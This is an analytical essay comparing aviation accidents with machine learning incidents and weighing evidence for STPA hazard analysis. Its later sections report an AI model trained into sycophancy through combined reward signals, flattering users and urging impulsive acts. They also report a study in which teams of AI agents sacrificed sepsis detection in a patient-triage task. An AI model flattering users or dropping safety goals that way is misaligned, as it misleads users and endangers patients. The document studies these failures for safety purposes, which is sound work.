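On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed that path.

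In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as chair of the NTSB, Homendy (2026) lists many factors that did not contribute to the collision. Neither aircraft had a relevant mechanical fault, and the crews and controllers were qualified and unlikely to have been tired. The tower had enough staff to give helicopters their own controller, but one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and had 12 aircraft on the radio about 90 seconds before the collision.

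The final report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains how equipment within its specifications still allowed the two aircraft to meet. The chart gave a maximum altitude of 200 feet for that part of Route 4. A helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, which puts the jet at about 275 feet. But the permitted errors in the helicopter's altimeter system could add up to 100 feet or more. With its altimeter reading 200 feet, the helicopter might really be at

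200 + 100 = 300 feet

and therefore above the jet's path. The crew probably believed they were below the limit, although the collision happened at about 278 feet.

Other interactions removed the remaining protections. When the controller first pointed out the jet, the helicopter crew did not receive the word "circling", which meant that the jet was heading for a different runway. Later, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but a crew member pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked part of the instruction. The instructor pilot twice reported seeing the jet, but was probably looking at one of the airplanes approaching the main runway. The jet's collision-avoidance system gave a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact. It gave no instruction to climb or descend, because its designers had disabled those instructions below 900 feet to reduce unnecessary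 alerts.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to review it regularly or act on recommendations. The NTSB also cited the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. The other causes it listed were the helicopter crew's failure to see and avoid the other aircraft, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter errors.

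This case had by far the clearest warnings of the three. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same place on 24 May 2013. Controllers then formed a working group, which former members say proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway. The NTSB found no written record of the proposal or of any reply. In 2022, the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA did not add them, saying that the term "hotspot" applied to movements on the ground.

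The FAA also had data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. On the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site, 260 of 523 helicopter flights went above the maximum altitude at some point.

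These figures look more alarming now than they might have at the time. The airport had 13.9 alerts telling pilots to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. An official using that ranking to judge where the next midair collision might happen would probably have looked at other airports first. But the ranking missed encounters close to the runway, where aircraft had the least room, because the system could not issue these alerts below 900 feet.

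The lack of earlier collisions was not strong evidence of safety either. The FAA first published the helicopter chart in 1986, and even 39 years without a collision would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one collision every 13 years.

### Foresight and hindsight

Once investigators know how an accident happened, they know which facts to connect. In the altimeter calculation, for example, only three numbers matter: the route's maximum altitude, the height of the approach and the permitted error. But before the collision, someone would have had to pick those three out of the thousands held by the FAA, the Army and the airline.

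An analysis made after an accident is weak evidence that the same method would have predicted it. In her lectures, Leveson uses control diagrams to explain clearly the Tu-204 accident and a similar one at Warsaw, but she drew them knowing which feedback had been wrong.

Hindsight can also make older methods look worse than they are. Leveson says in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that every accident she has seen had a probabilistic risk assessment showing that it could not happen. But suppose that 10,000 plants have accurate assessments, each giving a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. About ten plants will have one. Anyone who studies only those ten will find that every assessment gave the accident a very low probability, even though all the assessments were right. A fair test of the method would also have to include the plants without accidents. The MAX supports Leveson's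 criticism better, because investigators identified the mistaken assumptions behind the hazard's rating.

The same problem affects the warnings near Washington. Controllers at other airports may have proposed many changes that the FAA also rejected, with no accident afterwards. Nobody has counted them, so it is hard to say how seriously the FAA should have taken the Washington proposal. Still, the working group marked only three places on the chart, and the collision happened at one of them. The group had also given its reasons and proposed a remedy years earlier. This is good evidence that people can foresee at least some dangerous interactions.

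The controllers near Washington identified the danger from a near miss, their own experience and flight data, so the case is not evidence that people need STPA to foresee interaction accidents. The main failure was in responding to the hazard. A formal analysis might have given the controllers' proposal more weight, or forced someone at the FAA to record a reply, but it could also have ended up as another document that nobody acted on.

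### The falling risk of flying

Despite these accidents, flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that airline passengers' risk of death worldwide was one per 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Between 1968 and 1977, it was one per 350,000, about 39 times higher.

Perrow accepted that system accidents could be rare, so a low death rate does not refute him. Most of the improvement might have come from preventing simpler accidents, for example with more reliable engines and better weather forecasts.

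But the size of the fall does set a limit. Suppose that interaction accidents kill as many people per boarding today as they did around 1970. They can't account for more than the whole of today's risk, so they can have caused at most

1/39 ≈ 2.6%

of the risk then. Either interaction accidents were always a small part of the danger or the industry has learned to prevent many of them, even while adding far more software to its aircraft. Both possibilities count against a pessimistic reading of Perrow, in which complexity and tight coupling keep a system dangerous whatever engineers do. Neither rules out an occasional accident that nobody could have foreseen.

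The Washington collision also gives Perrow's theory little support. His system accidents come from interactions that nobody anticipated, but the controllers had anticipated the important interaction in this case. The mismatch at Cali fits his theory better, unless someone had noticed it before the crash.

The long fall in risk is stronger evidence of learning than of foresight. The FAA left the dangerous part of Route 4 on its charts for more than a decade after the near miss, then removed it about six weeks after the collision. An industry can become very safe over 50 years by correcting each hazard after an accident, but people die in those accidents. This approach also can't protect against a loss so large that it must never happen even once, because it corrects the hazard only after the loss.

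### How far the comparison with machine learning goes

In all three accidents, people misunderstood what was happening and received too little feedback to correct their mistake. A doctor who receives a risk score, or a manager who reads an AI agent's summary of its work, could easily be in a similar position. The score or summary may look normal, as the list of beacons did at Cali, even if the system has misinterpreted the task.

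Success can also make people less watchful. The NTSB thinks the Washington controller expected the helicopter to avoid the jet because pilots who said they could see other traffic had almost always kept clear of it. People who approve an agent's actions can become less watchful in the same way. They may also be slow to notice a problem, and an agent can do a lot of work in a few minutes. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took 14 to 204 seconds on average to detect something abnormal, depending on the event.

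But the automation in these aircraft mainly confused the people using it. Its designers, or an analyst who asked the right question, could read the rule that activated MCAS and work out when it would push the nose down. Even the developers of a large neural network can't do this, so an analyst who asks the same kind of question may only be able to run more tests.

Aviation also benefits from known physics. Engineers can calculate an airplane's height on a three-degree approach and add up the permitted errors in an altimeter. Nobody can write a comparable tolerance for how far a language model's answer may be from the truth on an unfamiliar request. Anyone with the right numbers could check the hazard near Washington by simple addition, but many hazards in machine learning have no such numbers.

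Aviation also changes slowly. The structure of the helicopter routes around Washington did not change significantly between 1991 and the accident, so a close call in 2013 was still relevant in 2025. A machine learning developer may replace a model several times before anyone collects enough reports to see a pattern.

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show the regulator that the design meets safety requirements. The regulator approved the MAX despite a bad assumption about pilots, but the process left a written record of Boeing's assumptions, which the NTSB could compare with what the pilots did. Many machine learning products need no such approval, and their developers may never have written down what they expect users to notice or correct.

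The last big difference is in reporting. US pilots and controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially since 1976, and the FAA may not use those reports to punish them. One of the FAA's data programmes holds radar records of more than 120 million flights. Even so, the FAA, the airline and the pilots' and controllers' unions told investigators they had not identified the collision risk from the data. Companies that use machine learning may have plenty of logs, but they seldom share them or agree on what counts as a near miss.

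Machine learning has some advantages over aviation. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from every customer within hours, whereas fitting new equipment to thousands of aircraft takes years. Engineers can also rerun a saved copy of the model on the inputs that came before a failure, changing one input at a time, which nobody can do with a pilot. But these advantages help mainly after something has gone wrong. The aviation cases therefore suggest that it is worth asking how people and automation might each respond wrongly to the other, but they give little reason to expect that developers could find the answers as easily as aircraft engineers could.

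### A fair test of foresight

To find out whether analysts can foresee interaction accidents, researchers would have to test them on cases whose outcomes they don't know. The researchers could collect the charts, procedures and safety data that existed on a certain date for a number of airports, some of which later had serious close calls, and ask the analysts where they expected trouble and why.

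Suppose there are 40 airports, ten of which later had a serious close call between a helicopter and an airplane, and the analysts have to pick ten. By guessing, they would get

10 × 10/40 = 2.5

right on average. If they got seven or more right, chance would be a poor explanation, because guessing does that well less than once in 1,000 attempts. They should also have to name the interaction they expected, since a busy airport might be an easy guess for other reasons. A second team with the same time and documents could use fault trees or simply ask experienced controllers, to show whether STPA adds anything.

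This test should use close calls instead of famous accidents, which the analysts would recognise. There are also many more close calls. Better still, analysts could make their predictions before anything happens. The FAA publishes helicopter charts for eight areas besides Washington, so a team could mark the most dangerous crossings on those charts, seal the results and compare them with the records a few years later. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a correct prediction. They would also have to limit how many places each team may mark, because a list of every crossing would include every accident site but wouldn't help an official with money to fix only three.

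The results would be easier to check if the FAA followed the NTSB's recommendation to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they occur. If the FAA moved a route because of a prediction, no accident might follow, and the prediction would look wrong. The researchers would therefore need to record every change the FAA made and judge the predictions partly by the close encounters that happened before each change.

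## Whether the analysis finds the hazards that matter

STPA has passed one small test in which the analysts did not know what had gone wrong. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, ran the test on the controls of a nuclear plant. Most of the other evidence comes from organisations, such as Google, that judged their own analyses.

### A blind test in nuclear power

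Engineers at power companies had told EPRI that the usual methods worked less well than they wanted on digital controls, so EPRI tried six methods on examples from real plants. Its team presented the results to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the hearing transcript is NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

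One example was a pump, driven by a steam turbine, that forces cooling water into a reactor in an emergency. During a routine test, the operators pressed the start button and the system shut itself off. They tried two or three times, with the same result.

A closed steam valve was leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The operators couldn't see this because the control room displayed water flow but not turbine speed. When they pressed the button, the valve began to open, but the controller did not register the command until the valve was 17% open. Until then, it would cut off the steam if the speed reached 1,000, a rule meant to protect an idle turbine from leaks. A turbine starting from rest could not reach that speed before the command registered, but this one was already turning fast enough to do so. Apart from the leak, which the designers knew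 could happen, everything worked as they had specified.

EPRI gave a block diagram of the system to two MIT researchers, John Thomas (co-author of the STPA handbook) and Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the fault. About three days later, they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave, which included the actual cause.

Another example was a set of pumps that supply cooling water to a plant's condenser. A technician replacing a failed communication module dropped a screw, which shorted out the board that the modules plug into and disabled a second module. Valves then closed on two of the pumps, and the plant shut down. The team also tried a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) on this system, an older method in which analysts use guide words to consider how each part might depart from its intended behaviour.

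| Method | Reactor cooling pump | Condenser pumps |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Found the cause without knowing the fault | No result presented |
| Fault tree | Would not show the cause, in the team's judgement | Showed that losing two modules could stop too many pumps |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Would not show the cause, in the team's judgement | Left out the failure of the shared board |
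| HAZOP | No result presented | Found the failure of the shared board, but apparently not blind |

The cooling pump result is useful evidence because hindsight could not have helped the analysts. But one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that finds only 5% of such causes. The two analysts were also among the people who knew STPA best. Their list contained other causes too, and a correct entry is weaker evidence when the list is longer.

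The study did not test the older methods as fairly as STPA. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* calls the case a blind study of multiple methods, but in the EPRI team's account only the STPA pair worked blind. For the cooling pump, the team stopped its fault tree at the hardware and left the digital controls to other methods. For the condenser pumps, it continued the tree into the digital controls and found a weakness it had not expected. Nobody at the hearing described a fair attempt to find the cooling pump's problem with a fault tree, though a fault tree might still have missed it because the software was working as specified.

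Committee member John Stetkar said STPA was just a truth table, a list of every combination of conditions, and that a person still had to judge each row. He also called the system simple, and said designers of emergency diesel generators had been bypassing protective shut-offs of this kind for 50 years. If he was right, an experienced engineer could have found the fault without a special method. Thomas replied that the table is only half of STPA, and that it gives an expert more guidance than a fault tree, which offers an empty box to fill in.

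EPRI doubted that any single method could be both complete enough and cheap enough. It suggested a fault tree for the plant as a whole, followed by STPA for the digital controls. STPA's developers make the stronger claim in *An STPA Primer* (2013) that the causes STPA finds include all those found by other techniques.

The best support for their claim is a Japanese spacecraft project that Kim describes in slides on using STPA for subsea equipment. In the spacecraft project, STPA found everything in the fault tree analysis and additional hazards. Kim also describes a US missile defence system that had already been through the standard analyses. Two people spent three months applying STPA to it and found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them. The delay suggests that officials took the flaws seriously, but new reviewers often find something new whatever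 method they use. The comparison would be fairer if another pair had spent three months on a new fault tree.

STPA's developers have also done much of the evaluation of the method. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated it, co-developer Thomas wrote the report, *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (2021), with three of the commission's staff.

### Google's results

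Google first used STPA in 2020. Mylius cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of Google's pilot, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. The account says the analysis would likely have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had done it up front. If each engineer spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five months of one person's work, a small effort compared with four major incidents.

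However, this judgement was made with hindsight. Google published the account and Thomas helped to write it, so neither author was neutral.

In a later description of the method, from December 2024, Google uses a 2021 outage as an example. One of its programs automatically reduces the computing resources reserved for a service that isn't using them. Incorrect feedback made a critical service appear to need far less than it did. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to send a notification. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

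Google's engineers had paid much more attention to how the program calculated a reduction than to the usage figures it received. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most of the company's developers design the commands in a system carefully but spend little or no time on the feedback. A control structure makes such gaps easy to notice. In one Google system, a diagram with only four boxes showed that one controller lacked information it needed. This is a good reason to expect the method to find real problems in software, even without a controlled comparison.

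Google says it has since found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking weeks of engineers' time. It fixed them with quick patches and longer-term redesign. In the talk *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Google engineer Klein (2025) says that using the method at the design stage has prevented major incidents, but his summary gives no figures.

The number of scenarios says little about the number of outages prevented. Suppose that an analysis finds 300 scenarios. If each has a 1% chance of causing an outage in a given year, fixing them all prevents about

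300 × 1% = 3

outages a year. If each has a chance of 0.01%, fixing them prevents one outage about every 33 years. Both lists would look equally impressive on the day the analysts finished. Google also asks more of STPA than of its usual reliability targets, because it wants the method to prevent losses that must never occur, such as breaches of privacy. For losses that rare, a few quiet years would be poor evidence that the method had worked.

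### Bad analyses and bad methods

The method's results depend heavily on who uses it. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop turned up. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to analyse their own systems. In an earlier two-day course on control structures, participants struggled to choose the right level of detail, which Holthaus says takes experience and help from experts. Google is therefore mainly short of people who can lead an analysis.

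A poor analysis can waste years. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe their audit of a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The team was talented, but the project was not producing the expected results. The auditors checked the project against SAE J3307, a standard that the engineering body SAE published in March 2025. It sets out what an organisation must do to claim it has carried out STPA, so that customers can write the standard into contracts.

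| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| – | Not applicable | 2 |

The project earned 12 of a possible 204 points, or about 6%. The team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the work the method requires. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviewing the results. They note in the project's defence that the standard did not exist until March 2025.

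They also say that without the standard, people might have concluded that STPA doesn't work. This is partly fair, because a badly done analysis doesn't test the method. But Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created its security version, and if its developers can explain every failure afterwards as bad practice, no failure will count against it. The standard could prevent this if an auditor scored each analysis before anyone knew whether it had found the right hazards, though a high score would still show only that the analysts had followed the steps.

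Thomas and Young cite the US Air Force as an example of good practice. It took about one to two weeks to apply STPA before a test flight of an aircraft flown by AI. This suggests that trained people can analyze a machine learning system quickly, but the speed of the analysis does not show how many hazards the Air Force missed.

### What a second analyst would find

Even experts can disagree about whether a row in the table describes something that could happen. In EPRI's analysis of the cooling pump, one row described a turbine turning too slowly while too much water flowed. Bruce Geddes, an engineer on EPRI's team, thought this was impossible. Thomas told him to keep the row, because valves leak and equipment breaks. An analyst working alone might have deleted it without learning that it mattered.

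The analysis of the condenser pumps used an older method, and it also depended on the people doing it. The engineers who left out the shared board had about 30 years of experience. At the hearing, Stetkar noticed that their table also omitted valves that might open when they shouldn't. The engineer who had worked on the fault tree said it did include these valves. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that in STPA, even the control structure can differ between analysts.

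Disagreement can be useful, because it gives a rough idea of how much both analysts have missed. Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards in a system and a second team, working separately, finds 30. They have 24 in common. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, the total is

30 / 60% = 50

Together, the teams have found 46 different hazards, so about four remain unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

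Some hazards are harder to find than others. If both teams leave the night shift out of their diagrams, neither will find any hazard that depends on it. There could be 50 such hazards without any change to the two lists, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Two teams that use different methods should give a better estimate because they are less likely to miss the same hazards, which is another argument for EPRI's combination of fault trees and STPA.

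### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

Some of STPA's users claim more than this. In workshop slides, Klein (2025) describes the method's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". His colleagues Ram and Holthaus (2025) are more careful in *STPA for program management*. They took about 50 hours over four months to analyse a programme that selects training material on generative AI for Google's staff, and they call the result accurate but not exhaustive.

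As with context tables, an analysis can be complete only for the conditions that someone thought to include. EPRI's diagram of the cooling pump showed a valve that could be open or closed. Only people who knew how real valves behave could add that a closed valve might leak enough to keep a turbine turning.

Analysts also can't confirm that the finished list contains every hazard, because they would need to compare it with a list already known to be complete, and no such list exists. Accidents reveal some of the omissions, but only after the loss, and the absence of accidents may be luck.

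Leveson seems to accept this limit. The blog post *Safe by design?* (2020) uses the heading "All we can do is find problems" for its account of her talk on whether anyone can assure that a system is safe. On that view, an analysis that finds nothing wrong does not prove that the system is safe, and a developer should not present it to a regulator as proof.

### Letting AI do the analysis

If experts are the scarce resource, AI could do some of their work, but early results were poor. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out STPA and another method, FRAM, by themselves. ChatGPT generally gave more comprehensive answers and kept closer to the requested format, but both failed to apply systems thinking. Neither built properly on its answers to earlier prompts, which is a serious weakness in STPA because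 each step uses the results of the one before.

Language models have improved so much since then that these results are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. Mylius expected such progress. He argues that STPA suits language models better than an open-ended search for risks does, because it divides the work into small, defined tasks and records how each result follows from earlier ones. People can then check one link without repeating the whole analysis. He says other systematic methods have the same advantage.

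The effort may simply move from writing scenarios to judging them. If a model produces 10,000 loss scenarios overnight and an engineer needs ten minutes to decide whether each one matters, reviewing them all would take about 1,670 hours, or nearly 42 working weeks. If a second model first narrowed them to 500, the engineer could finish in about two weeks. But if 100 of the original scenarios were important and the second model kept 90 of them, it would discard the other ten before anyone had read them.

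AI could be most useful for repeating an analysis. Few developers would pay a team of experts to revisit the loss scenarios every time they replace a model. Mylius points out that a good control structure already makes it easier to see which control actions a change affects. An AI could identify the old scenarios that the update might affect and propose new tests. The work would then be cheap enough to do at every release, with people reviewing only the differences.

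Drawing the first diagram would still require people who know the workplace. A language model may have learned in training that valves leak and that nurses grow tired of false alarms. But it won't take into account that the staff on one ward have started silencing alerts at night unless someone tells it or gives it the records. And if the system under analysis contains a similar model, both may miss the same things.

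The cooling pump would be a poor test for an AI analyst today, because the answer has been public since 2013 and may be in the analyst's training data. Researchers would need to use unpublished faults instead.

### A trial on machine learning systems

Mylius suggests that AI companies begin with a small pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with the hazards the company had already identified, and record the cost. The pilot would be cheap and could quickly produce useful findings. But long lists of new scenarios would count as success, and the company would again be judging itself.

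A more decisive trial could adapt the test proposed for airports to 30 machine learning systems already in use, such as hospital alerts and coding agents, whose owners have kept incident records. Teams using STPA, teams using fault trees and experienced staff would work from the documents that existed when each system launched. Each team could list at most 20 scenarios, ranked by importance.

An auditor would then score the STPA analyses against SAE J3307, and score the fault trees in a similar way, before anyone opened the incident records. Independent judges would compare the scenarios with the incidents without knowing which method had produced each scenario. A scenario as vague as "the model gives a wrong answer" would not count, since it matches almost any incident.

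The trial would need far more than one success. Suppose that experienced staff foresee 30% of serious incidents and STPA teams foresee 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

incidents for each method, where 7.84 is the standard factor for that chance of detection and the usual 5% risk of a false positive. With 30 systems, that is three incidents per system. The real number would be higher, because incidents in the same system tend to resemble one another.

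Finding hazards is useful only if someone then removes them, so a second trial should count losses. A company with hundreds of systems can't analyse them all at once, so it could choose at random which to analyse first, then compare their incidents over the next year with those of the systems still waiting. This avoids withholding known serious hazards from, say, a hospital, which would be unethical. Google has enough services and outages to run this trial on ordinary software now.

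In both trials, the judges should separate incidents that began inside a model from those that began in its connections with people and other software. STPA could do well on one group and badly on the other, and a single average would hide the difference.

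## Whether machine learning accidents start between components or inside the model

People classifying incidents would need a rule to separate those that began inside a model from those that began in its connections. One workable rule is that an accident started between components if an analyst could have written the unsafe interaction into a control structure without examining the model's internals. It started inside the model if the analyst would have had to know why the model behaved as it did.

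The entry has to be specific, because an analyst could write "the model gives a wrong output" about almost any accident. It should name the conditions that made the output dangerous and something outside the model that could have prevented the loss. The rule covers only whether an analyst could have written the entry, not whether anyone would have thought of it beforehand.

### A test car in Tempe

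On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Drugs had probably impaired her judgement. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) provides a timeline from the car's records.

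| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
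| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The wrong classifications did so much harm because the surrounding software discarded its record of where an object had been whenever the object's classification changed. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known direction. The software also made no allowance for jaywalkers, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them and operators often met them.

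Uber had programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The operator got no alert during that second. If the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, it did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds and hit the woman at 63 km/h. Police measured how hard it could brake on that road. At its speed when the system recognised the emergency, about 70 km/h, full braking would have stopped it in

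19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres

where 19.3 is the speed in metres per second and 9.0 is the deceleration in metres per second squared. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. The system had been misclassifying her for more than four seconds, and there was still time to reduce the harm.

Volvo's own emergency braking was also off. It switched off whenever Uber's system was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

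The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two operators in each car. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the operator, although they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the few checks they made in the year before the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. An analyst could have put nearly all of this in a control structure. One loss scenario would be that the software fails to brake for a person because each new classification erases its record of that person's movement. To write this scenario, the analyst would need to know that classifications can change, but not why they change.

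Uber later removed the braking delay, kept each object's history, left Volvo's braking on and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software braked in time. But it also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation can't show how much the other changes would have achieved alone.

The NTSB does not explain why the classification kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. It treats such errors as normal in a system under development and recommends more layers of protection against them. This advice is sensible, but the crash looks like an interaction accident partly because the investigators concentrated on what surrounded the classifier.

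### A flattering update

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is harder to classify. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers and scoring these with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

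Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 6 points. With either new signal alone, the frank answer still wins by 4 points. With both, its lead is

10 − 6 − 6 = −2

and training now favours flattery. Engineers who tested the signals one at a time would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's changes were not all reward signals, so the real process was less tidy.

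An analyst who included the training process in the control structure could have found part of the problem. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so a training signal based on approval may reward flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The control structure would therefore have shown a constraint on the model with no feedback about whether the model met it.

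But the analyst could not have predicted that this combination would cause the failure. The changes all acted on the same network, where their effects are entangled, so OpenAI could discover their combined effect only by training the model with all of them and testing it.

OpenAI tested the model, but the decision to launch it was a second point where parts of the system interacted badly. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on what users liked, so flattery that skewed one would probably skew the other.

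Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI saw from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs the driverless taxis it runs there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step early on, out of caution, and it had worked in smaller outages.

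Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of these were at dark signals. It said the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level and staff took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

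A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 20 a minute. Cars rarely wait long if 15 requests arrive every minute, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the last one will wait ten minutes, even though every car and staff member is following the procedure.

The delays also affected emergency services. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo told a city hearing the surge in requests from cars had slowed the hotline too. The backlog therefore also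 delayed feedback that Waymo could have used to find where its cars were doing the most harm.

This is the clearest interaction accident of the three. The confirmation from remote staff is a control action, and it becomes unsafe when it comes too late. An analyst who knew nothing about the networks that drive the cars could still have asked what happens when hundreds of cars need confirmation at once. Koopman, the safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the accident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

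There had also been a warning in an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Since the power cut, Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Neither change required Waymo to explain why a car's confidence varies from one dark junction to the next.

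### Responsibility in teams of agents

It is hard to tell from an accident what would have happened in a different organisation. Researchers can test this with AI agents by keeping the model the same and changing the organisation around it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues did this with five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 synthetic patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost would be at least

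(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Sometimes a single agent did the whole job. In other runs, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers, all using the same model. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

The teams usually sacrificed more safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

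The researchers then had a model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Team members tended to keep to their own part of the job and did these things less often. Averaged over the models, single agents led by 24.1 points. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the lead fell to 3.9, so the behaviours account for

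(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, usually helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program, and neither did a group chat.

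An analyst could have found this problem from the team's control structure, in which no controller was responsible for the number of missed cases. The reviewers added feedback, but nobody had to act on the overall result.

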